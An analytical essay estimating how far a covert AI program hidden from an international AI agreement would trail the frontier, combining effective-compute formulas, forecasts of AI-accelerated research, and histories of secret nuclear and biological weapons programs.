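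Safety tests are hard to separate from training methods, which makes it difficult to compromise by publishing only the tests. For example, outsiders need details of a company's training to find out whether it is training its model to reason in a form that people can't read, and a covert program could copy those details.

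## How far behind the open frontier a hidden program would be

A hidden program has fewer chips, wastes more of their output, loses more time to breakdowns and may use older methods. Effective compute, the measure introduced at the start, puts all these losses on one scale:

effective compute = chips × time in use × training efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

Time in use is the number of hours the chips run. Training efficiency is the share of the chips' work that contributes to training the model after losses, such as those from splitting a run among sites. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability the program's methods get from each useful operation.

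The penalty, P, is the open program's effective compute divided by the hidden program's. Suppose an open program has a million H100-equivalents and a hidden one has 100,000, a factor of 10. The open program's chips run 90% of the time and the hidden program's run 60%, a factor of 1.5. Using small sites reduces the hidden program's effective compute by a factor of 3.3, as in the earlier example of distributed training, and its methods are half as efficient, a factor of 2. Multiplying these factors gives a P of about 100. The inputs are invented, but none is extreme.

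P also depends on which open program is used for comparison. It measures the penalty from hiding alone only if the same country could have run the open program. If the comparison is with the world's leading company, P also includes handicaps the country would face even without hiding, such as export controls.

### From a penalty to years

If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then L years ago it was smaller than today's by a factor of g^L. A hidden program is now where the frontier was when that factor equaled P, so:

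lag behind the moving frontier = log P / log g

With P = 100 and g = 10, the lag is two years.

The time the hidden program needs to reach a fixed level, here the open program's level today, depends on its own yearly growth factor, h:

time to a fixed level = log P / log h

With P = 100, it needs 4.2 years if h = 3 and 11.4 years if h = 1.5.

A penalty that puts a hidden program two years behind the frontier would take the program more than two years to make up, because it grows more slowly. The frontier made its last hundredfold gain in two years by adding chips and improving its methods at the same time. A hidden program with a fixed stock of chips would have to make the same gain with better methods alone.

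The lag also grows from its initial two years. If g = 10 and h = 3, the gap in effective compute between the programs widens by a factor of 3.3 every year. After three years the hidden program trails the frontier by about 3.6 years, although its own effective compute has grown 27-fold. The growing lag would reassure a government worried about losing a race, but a government worried that anyone at all might build a dangerous system would care more about the 27-fold growth.

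A slower frontier makes the lag longer for the same P, because the frontier took more years to cover the distance. At g = 3, a P of 100 means a lag of 4.2 years instead of two. If an agreement stops the frontier entirely, as MIRI's draft nearly would, g is 1, log g is zero and the first formula is undefined. The only meaningful measure is then how long the hidden program takes to reach a fixed level.

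Because both formulas use logarithms, errors in the estimated number of hidden chips matter less than one might expect. Doubling P adds 0.6 years to the time to a fixed level at h = 3 and 1.7 years at h = 1.5. Scher's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 undetected H100-equivalents spans a factor of 50. Across that range, the time changes by 3.6 years at h = 3 and nearly ten years at h = 1.5, so the number of hidden chips matters most when research is slow.

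The values of g and h in these examples are rough but realistic. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, g would be 15 and the lag for P = 100 would be 1.7 years. An h of 3 describes a program that gets no new chips but keeps up with the historical rate of algorithmic progress. An h of 1.5 is close to what Scher expects if the field loses its best researchers.

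The formula treats algorithmic efficiency as one number, although some methods help more in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If a hidden program could do only small runs, the true P would be larger than the product of the separate losses.

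### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project built its own model of covert projects for Plan A, in which a Chinese effort starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The team assumes that both China's diversion and US enforcement of the plan are competent. Its 80% interval for what China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners expect to miss 1.5% of chips, which is just above that range.

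In one version of the model, the median amount diverted was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as much as the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI in November 2026. This doesn't account for inspectors finding the diverted chips later. The side scenario in which China cheats uses the lower figure given earlier, about 500,000 out of 200 million. Roughly half of the 200 million are used for AI research and development, so the lawful projects together have about 200 times as much research computing as the hidden one.

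Another of the team's comparisons is more useful for estimating the time to a fixed level. A member of the team wrote that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. If small sites cut that by a further factor of 3.3, P is again about 100, and the project needs 4.2 years at h = 3, or 11.4 years at h = 1.5, to match where those companies were before the deal.

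The team's estimate is for a higher level, AI as good as top human experts. If reaching that level takes ten times the effective compute the companies had before the deal (an invented figure), P is 1,000 and the times become 6.3 and 17 years. The scenario's deal begins around the start of 2029, so a hidden project would reach that level before 2040 only if its effective compute grew by a factor of about 1.9 or more every year. Without new chips, all of that growth would have to come from better methods.

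The team puts the chance that a covert project would reach that level undetected before 2040 at about 10%. Such a project has to succeed technically and stay hidden. With invented figures, a one-in-three chance of getting there in time and a 30% chance of escaping detection until then multiply to give 10%.

The team's low number isn't due only to the shortage of chips. The lawful projects' expert-level AIs would greatly help a covert project, but it would have trouble using them for AI research because data centers would monitor what customers did with them. The team also expects that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and ways to check what AI chips are doing without exposing private data will leave little room for a covert project. The lie detectors would have to be far better than the polygraph. One member of the team thought inspectors would very probably find a project of this size even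 without the lie detectors, but was less sure.

The team also gives a roughly 50% chance that the deal will collapse or badly degrade by the time lawful AI reaches that level, which is about five times the chance it gives a secret project of succeeding.

In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more effort could significantly improve the analysis.

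Readers have objected that the model may not allow for a sudden breakthrough. One started from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which would let 1.5 million H100-equivalents run more than a million simulated brains. He imagined a secret project running one of them at 100 times normal speed, so that it lived through 25 years in three months, and then training copies of it in thousands of specialties. The estimate doesn't show how to write such a program. A member of the team replied that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, but would worry more if Plan A increased the effort going into them.

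The same reader asked what would prevent a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to ban. This is harder to answer because, in the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning before the two presidents ban it. A hidden project would therefore at least know which line of research to pursue.

Another reader pointed to the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company uses about 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop a superintelligent AI, running its chips at 30% of their peak speed. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years to do the same computing in 8-bit arithmetic, or about eight and a half in 16-bit, which an H100 runs half as fast. But the fictional company's AI was already doing the research, and a hidden project that started a year before AI could automate coding would not have an AI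 that capable.

### How fast algorithms have improved

For a program that gets no new chips, h is its rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three older estimates of this rate for language models. Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling price of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. With P = 100, a program would take between 3.3 and 4.4 years to reach a fixed level at these rates, so their differences hardly matter here.

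A later experiment found slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they improved efficiency by a factor of about 44, or a factor of 1.9 a year. The hidden project in the last example would need the same rate to reach expert-level AI by 2040.

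Patel and Han used only public methods, and their largest runs were just 10^19 FLOP, so companies with secret methods and larger models may have improved faster. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. But data accounted for most of the improvement, and a hidden program could download the same data.

They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making much larger runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable. A hidden program with a fixed stock of chips would have little use for that, so its h might be lower than the rate of algorithmic progress at companies that keep adding chips.

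### The acceleration of 2026

All these rates are from a period when people did most of the research. Two analyses METR published in November 2026 suggest that progress has since sped up.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity scores that OpenAI had released for 13 models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case text from OpenAI's own code, so a lower score is better. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

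More chips, better data and better algorithms all lower log-perplexity, and the graph can't separate them, so it doesn't show that h has risen sevenfold. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It could then have fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of spare computing power at once. A covert program could copy the research if it leaked, but not the spare computing power.

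Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that log-perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but mostly through later stages of training that log-perplexity doesn't measure. He also reports Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, but doubts it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's own pretraining curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but likewise warned that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

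The other analysis is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The roughly doubled pace described earlier is relative to March 2024 through October 2025. The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, but Lorica reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

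AI help with research could explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, but so could a one-time gain from reasoning models. In a comment on METR's findings, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. On most of its measures, reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models did, though it found no acceleration on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

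If METR is right, algorithms must be improving much more than twice as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that effective compute grows through both chips and algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithms that used to become three times as efficient in a year would now become 16 to 27 times as efficient.

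Researchers must have sped up more than algorithmic progress has, because that progress also depends on experiments, which need chips. Cotra assumes that research labor and experiments matter equally, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls the figure very uncertain.

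### Late agreements and automated research

The table shows how long a hidden program would take to reach a fixed level, depending on how far below that level it starts and how fast it grows. A growth factor of 20 corresponds to AI speeding up research as much as Cotra's figures imply.

| Shortfall at the start | h = 1.5 | h = 3 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
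| 100-fold | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000-fold | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 10,000-fold | 22.7 years | 8.4 years | 3.1 years |

A covert program probably couldn't reach h = 20 through its own research, because AI researchers and their experiments both need chips. In Cotra's simple model, a program with a thirtieth of a leading company's research labor and experiments would make discoveries at a thirtieth of the company's pace. Even if the company's algorithms improved 20-fold a year, the program's would improve only about 10% a year, and it would need more than 40 years to make up a 100-fold shortfall. This is surely too pessimistic for a good small team, which can try its best ideas first. Still, it suggests that a hidden program would get most of its progress from other people's discoveries.

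Plan A would let a hidden project read many of the discoveries made by lawful research. The planners guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. Suppose a hidden project starts 1,000-fold short of the target in 2029 and makes no discoveries of its own. To keep it from reaching the target before 2040, governments would have to hold lawful algorithmic progress to about 2.6-fold a year. That is slightly slower than the historical rate and far slower than the current rate implied by Cotra's figures.

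One skeptic quoted earlier doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. If progress starts at 20-fold a year, halving the pace leaves about 4.5-fold a year (the square root of 20), and the hidden project would reach the target in about seven years, around the end of 2035. Plan A's estimate of covert projects therefore depends heavily on whether governments can slow algorithmic progress, perhaps more than on how many chips inspectors find.

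The agreement's start date also matters. If the frontier grows tenfold a year and a violator hides the same share of the world's computing whenever the agreement begins, delaying the agreement by a year moves the hidden program up about one row in the table. At h = 3, that shortens the program's path to the dangerous level by 2.1 years, so it would start a year later but get there about a year sooner. At h = 1.5, it would get there nearly five years sooner.

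If an agreement comes late, the violator also starts with AI systems that are better at research. A member of the Plan A team wrote that covert projects become "much more worrying" if the deal starts once AI can fully automate coding. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before that point, and the member thought an even earlier start would be better.

Some recent forecasts leave less time than the scenario does. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research was the end of 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings points to superintelligence within a year. These forecasts extend short, disputed trends, but if any is roughly right, a deal made in 2029 would come too late to meet the scenario's condition, and the 10%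 estimate would be too low.

A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow everyone down. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by this shortage, which rules out the strongest versions of the argument that it would be a bottleneck. He still thinks it's plausible that the bottleneck will appear later. A hidden program would probably hit it first, because it would have far fewer chips to test its AI researchers' ideas on.

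## How fast covert weapons programs went

These estimates of a hidden AI program's speed all come from models. Secret weapons programs provide a different kind of evidence, because historians know roughly how many people some of them employed, what they cost and how long they took. The nuclear programs are the best documented. They show what tends to slow secret work down, but not how many years secrecy would delay an AI program.

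The Manhattan Project, America's effort to build the first atomic bombs, is the most famous example but a misleading one. It began in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, at a cost of about $2 billion. The project was secret, but it could be enormous because it had wartime priority for money, materials and scientists, and no inspectors to fool. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a description by the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp of one of the project's plants, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A program hiding from satellites and inspectors could not build anything like it, so the project's speed doesn't show that such a program would face little delay.

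### Iraq and Libya

Iraq had to hide its weapons program from inspectors. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq then started a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb while staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Estimates of the cost of Iraq's nuclear program differ about tenfold. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, also count 7,000 scientists, along with 20,000 workers, and put the cost at $5 billion to $10 billion. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts it at about $1 billion. The estimates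 may differ partly because they count different things.

After ten years, Iraq had no bomb and had not produced any highly enriched uranium of its own. Albright (1997) gives the timetable in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. Iraq chose its main enrichment method in 1981 but did not sign a contract for its first production plant until 1987. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the plant was at least a year late and would not have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium until 1992 at the earliest. Iraq's leaders then ordered a crash program to build one bomb within six months, using reactor fuel Iraq already had under international inspection. The crash program was several months behind schedule when American bombing stopped it five months later.

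Nobody knows when Iraq would have succeeded without the war. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have had its first bomb in 1994 at the earliest, and Hymans considers even that date too early. If Iraq had succeeded in the mid-1990s, the secret program would have taken about 13 to 15 years.

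The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer blames much of the delay on how Iraq's government worked. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks), she describes scientists spending days in meetings blaming each other for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the nuclear program.

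Libya did much worse. Its scientists spent the 1980s trying and failing to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most modern programs use to enrich uranium. The government later bought centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it abandoned the program in 2003, after three decades, without coming close to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer writes that some expensive equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other machines in their packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would damage them.

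### South Africa, Biopreparat and Aum Shinrikyo

South Africa secretly built six simple bombs with no more than 400 people and for less than $1 billion. It dismantled them before announcing in 1993 that they had existed. The United States had suspected a weapons program but knew little about it, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear*, an interview with the political scientist Vipin Narang. South Africa succeeded with about a seventeenth as many people as Iraq employed scientists.

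Biopreparat was a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons under cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. Moscow set it up in the early 1970s, soon after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned little about Biopreparat until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Biopreparat is the closest precedent for a great power cheating on an AI agreement, although an AI agreement would probably have inspectors.

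The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was far smaller. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then used nerve gas to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

| Program | Hidden from | Staff | Cost | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Wartime enemies, the Soviet Union and the public | 12,000 at one plant alone | About $2 billion in 1940s dollars | About 3 years | Working bombs |
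| Iraq after 1981 | Inspectors and foreign governments | 7,000 scientists and perhaps 20,000 workers | $1–10 billion | 10 years, until the Gulf War | No bomb |
| Libya | Inspectors and foreign governments | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | About 30 years | No bomb |
| South Africa (nuclear) | Foreign governments and its own public | Up to 400 | Under $1 billion | 1970s and 1980s | Six bombs |
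| Biopreparat | Other members of the treaty | Tens of thousands | No reliable figure | Nearly 20 years | Weapons, but few for its size |
| Aum Shinrikyo (biological) | Japanese police | A small group | No reliable figure | A few years | No working weapon |

### How hiding interferes with learning

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons, argues that a program's success depends on how well its staff create knowledge and pass it on. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down, so a technician usually has to show the next person how to make a delicate process work. Compartmentalization hinders this because the people who develop a process may never work beside those who carry it out on a large scale.

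Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found the same obstacles in the small biological programs of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo as in much larger ones. In her later book of the same name, she argues that the measures a program takes to stay hidden conflict with the conditions it needs to produce knowledge. Her chapter on the Soviet program is titled "Failed Integration". If she is right, hiring more people would not fully make up for the effects of secrecy, because staff would still be unable to learn from each other.

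But none of these cases shows how the same team would have done without secrecy. *Book review*, an online discussion of the book, also concludes that all five programs in the book yielded little. The United States ended its program, one of the five, in 1969, before the treaty existed. That program never had to hide from treaty partners, so covertness can't be the whole explanation for its poor results.

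South Africa's record also suggests that a covert program's success depends partly on the technology. The same government ran a secret nuclear program that worked and a secret biological program that achieved little. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview about her research, discusses why biological programs face difficulties that nuclear ones don't. AI research depends less on manual skill than nuclear or biological work, although engineers still learn from experience how to keep a large training run going.

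### Political interference

Hymans thinks poor management has done more than secrecy to slow nuclear programs. He counts 17 projects whose governments firmly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years on average. The difference in success rates is unlikely to be luck, because if the ten successes had been spread at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been only about 0.6%.

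The slowdown is surprising because later programs could use published science and buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent. Hymans rejects lack of money as an explanation, because the countries that failed had higher average incomes than the ones that succeeded ($5,520 per person against $3,773, in 1990 dollars). He also rejects the NPT as the main cause, because the slowdown began in the 1970s and the treaty's inspections were weak until the early 1990s.

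His own explanation is that scientists do better work when they control how they do it. Most of the early programs were in countries whose institutions discouraged politicians from meddling in technical decisions, while many later ones were in countries where a single ruler could overrule the experts or promote people for loyalty.

China's bomb looks like an exception, because Mao Zedong was such a ruler, yet China tested its first device in 1964, after only nine years. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put technical skill ahead of political loyalty. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists to work on farms, wrecked China's nuclear submarine project, and might have wrecked the bomb project too if it had been slightly slower.

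Braut-Hegghammer agrees that weak institutions were the problem, but she found that the rulers of Iraq and Libya mostly left their scientists alone, interfering too little to find out what was going wrong. Even Kamil, who had a reputation for brutality, never carried out his threat to imprison people who deliberately caused delays. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* summarizes how both rulers had weakened their states to protect their own power. Saddam divided Iraq's government into competing parts, and Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's.

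Hymans could, however, point to Saddam's earlier imprisonment of Iraq's leading nuclear physicist. According to Reiter, Saddam kept him in prison from 1979 until September 1981, when he needed him for the secret program. A ruler can damage a program by interfering at one time and by failing to supervise it at another.

### How often hiding succeeds

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that how a state pursues the bomb affects its chance of getting it. He calls six countries sprinters: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. They were strong enough to build weapons without fear of being stopped. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea relied on a powerful country's protection or tolerance. States with neither that strength nor such backing had to hide their programs.

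Of the ten states that relied on hiding their nuclear weapons programs, only South Africa built a bomb, according to Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book *Seeking The Bomb*. Narang counts 19 states that tried to build one and ten that succeeded, so all nine that didn't rely on hiding succeeded.

That comparison exaggerates the harm from secrecy, because states don't choose these strategies at random. The sprinters had more money and scientists, and nobody could easily attack them. A weak state that had worked openly might have failed even sooner.

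Hiders also failed for reasons unrelated to slow research. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, when Narang says Syria was within weeks of the "finish line", and war stopped Iraq's program. The one-in-ten success rate therefore reflects the chance of being caught as well as the time the work takes, so it can't be converted into a delay for an AI program. Switzer adds that Narang's theory is a rough guide that no one can test statistically.

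A great power that broke an AI agreement would have the money and scientists of a sprinter, but it would have to work in secret like a hider. None of Narang's ten hiders was in that position.

### Kemp's small teams

The best evidence that secret work can be quick and cheap comes from centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help. In the passage that Milan quotes, Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for Iraq's program.

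Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". A report published by the National Security Archive (2012) shows that an American nuclear contractor had already warned about small secret centrifuge plants half a century earlier.

Kemp's and Hymans's findings seem to conflict because Kemp looked at whether countries could build centrifuges, and Hymans at whether they finished a bomb. Several of Kemp's countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons, so they had less reason to hide their work. Their experience shows how little a well-run organization needs to build centrifuges, but not how much more it would need to do so in secret.

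Kemp also accepts that organization matters. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the hard part is knowing how to run a research program, and that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, seem to have held their programs back. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp still sees some use in export controls, which force a country to develop the machines itself and spend time fixing their faults.

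### Secrecy or weak institutions?

Comparing the programs suggests that weak institutions caused more of the delay than secrecy did. Iraq, Libya and South Africa all worked in secret, but Iraq made far more progress than Libya, and South Africa finished its bombs with a small staff. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, their results should have been more similar.

But secrecy slowed Iraq's program. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the Israeli attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program where none had existed, and forced it to take a harder and slower technical route. Carpenter and Grufman, who summarized her article for an arms control group, report that the need for greater secrecy slowed the work. Saddam also forbade the program to seek foreign help, probably to avoid discovery. Kamil ignored the rule in the late 1980s, and Albright considers the German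 expertise Iraq then obtained crucial to its steady progress on centrifuges.

The two causes can also make each other worse. An open program has outside scientists who can point out that it is failing, but Saddam had to rely on people who were afraid to tell him. Secrecy may therefore do more damage in a badly run state.

Hymans's averages show that the later successful programs took about 2.4 times as long as the early ones (17 years against seven). If weak institutions had doubled the time, to take a hypothetical figure, secrecy and all other causes together would have added only about another 20%. The averages leave out programs that failed, so the total slowdown was probably larger. Still, the nuclear record gives little reason to expect that secrecy alone would slow a competent great power as much as Iraq's problems slowed Iraq.

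### The programs nobody found

Any list of covert programs leaves out those that stayed hidden. If South Africa had never revealed its bombs, Narang's list might show nine hiders and no successes. If two other states had secretly succeeded, the true success rate would be three in twelve (25%) instead of one in ten (10%).

Iran's centrifuge program ran for more than 15 years before outsiders exposed it in 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Western intelligence services and the IAEA discovered the scale of Iraq's program only after the Gulf War. Kemp warns that small centrifuge plants are extremely hard to detect.

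The missing programs may have been failures, however. A government could try for a few years, make no progress and quietly give up, and counting such cases would lower the success rate. Undiscovered nuclear successes are probably rare, because a country that wants to deter its enemies has to let them suspect it has a bomb.

This reassurance is weaker for AI, because a government could use a powerful secret model for research or hacking without revealing that the model exists.

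The known programs are also a biased sample. Historians have unusually good records for Iraq because it lost a war and had to admit inspectors. After Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. A well-run program in a state that never lost a war would leave far fewer records, so the historical record may make covert work look more chaotic than it usually is.

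Interrupted programs cause another problem, because nobody can tell how long they would have taken. Counting Iraq as a failure after ten years treats it the same as a program that could never have worked. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, points out that Narang also leaves out states that never seriously considered a bomb. The difficulty of building one in secret may have deterred some of them, an effect that would be missing from the record.

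### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count nuclear material. But a bomb program needs a minimum amount of enriched uranium to build a weapon. AI chips have no such threshold, because a program with half as many can train a smaller model or run for twice as long. Companies around the world also use AI chips for ordinary business, while few organizations have any reason to own weapon-grade uranium.

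AI is much easier to copy than weapons technology. Libya bought centrifuges but could not make them work because it lacked the people who knew how. A covert program that stole or downloaded an AI model would not need the people who built it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge therefore applies to training a new model, but much less to using someone else's.

AI technology also changes faster than nuclear weapons technology. In the Nextgov article, Kemp says that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stayed the same while countries' abilities have grown. A bomb that took 30 years to build would still work, but an AI model that took 30 years could be obsolete. Delay therefore hurts an AI program more than a nuclear one if the AI program is trying to keep up with the frontier.

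Fast technical progress helps a covert program that only has to reach a fixed level of capability. If the plant Kemp describes needed 50 people, the staff required to enrich uranium would have fallen 240-fold from Oak Ridge in about 20 years. The true improvement was smaller, because Oak Ridge produced far more uranium than a plant making enough for one bomb a year. At the historical threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall about 240-fold in five years.

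Partial success is also more useful in AI than in uranium enrichment. Iraq got nothing useful from the tiny quantities of uranium it had enriched. An AI program that fell short of its goal could still have a model good enough to write software, analyze intelligence or help with the program's own research. Its leaders could also try the model themselves, which would make it harder for scientists to hide a lack of progress for years, as Iraq's scientists did. Useful results would make it easier to justify the cost of continuing, though using them outside the program could expose it.

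## Secrecy, accidents and safety practice

Secret weapons programs also had accidents, which can be cited as evidence that hidden AI programs would be unsafe. But it is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to them, because the programs were also rushed, used new and unreliable equipment and, in the Soviet cases, belonged to a state that hid bad news of every kind. Secrecy can do harm before an accident by keeping people from learning that something is dangerous, and afterward by keeping anyone from warning the victims.

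### Oak Ridge

The best evidence that secrecy can cause an accident is a near miss at Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project, which the physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below*. Workers there were learning to purify uranium, and the Army had told most of them nothing about what it was for. Senior staff knew what they were separating but not how the bomb worked. Their measurements kept coming out wrong, so Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it might explode. The danger was a chain reaction, whose radiation could have killed people nearby.

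The Army had considered this risk but got the physics wrong. It knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But it was basic knowledge at Los Alamos that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons are so much more effective that a small fraction of that amount would have been enough.

Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Feynman to explain them. He found that workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall, a danger Segrè had missed. A colonel wanted Feynman to provide only the rules, without the physics behind them. Feynman answered, as his director Robert Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel gave in after five minutes. The engineers then learned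 to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

Secrecy probably caused most of this danger. The people who understood slow neutrons and the people who handled the uranium worked for the same project, but Army policy kept them apart. Wartime haste made the danger worse, since the Army was planning a large plant while its workers were still practicing the chemistry. Poor equipment had little to do with it, and the remedy was mainly to space the boxes farther apart and add cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. This account rests on one man's memory, as told in an entertaining talk decades later, and nobody can say how close the plant came to disaster.

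Los Alamos physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin understood chain reactions well, but that knowledge alone did not keep them safe. Both received fatal doses of radiation while doing risky experiments by hand, Daghlian in 1945 and Slotin in 1946.

Oak Ridge also became safer without anyone publishing anything. A covert AI program could do the same by letting the researchers who find a model's faults talk freely to the engineers who give that model access to other computers, but this would increase the risk of leaks.

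### Mayak

Mayak, the Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, opened in the Urals in 1948. In September 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. According to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, the explosion released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity and contaminated land up to about 300 kilometers away. The authorities evacuated the worst-hit villages within ten days, but residents had already received estimated external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligray, enough to make some people ill. Villagers 35 to 55 kilometers from the plant waited up to 250 days for evacuation and received 50 to 270 milligray.

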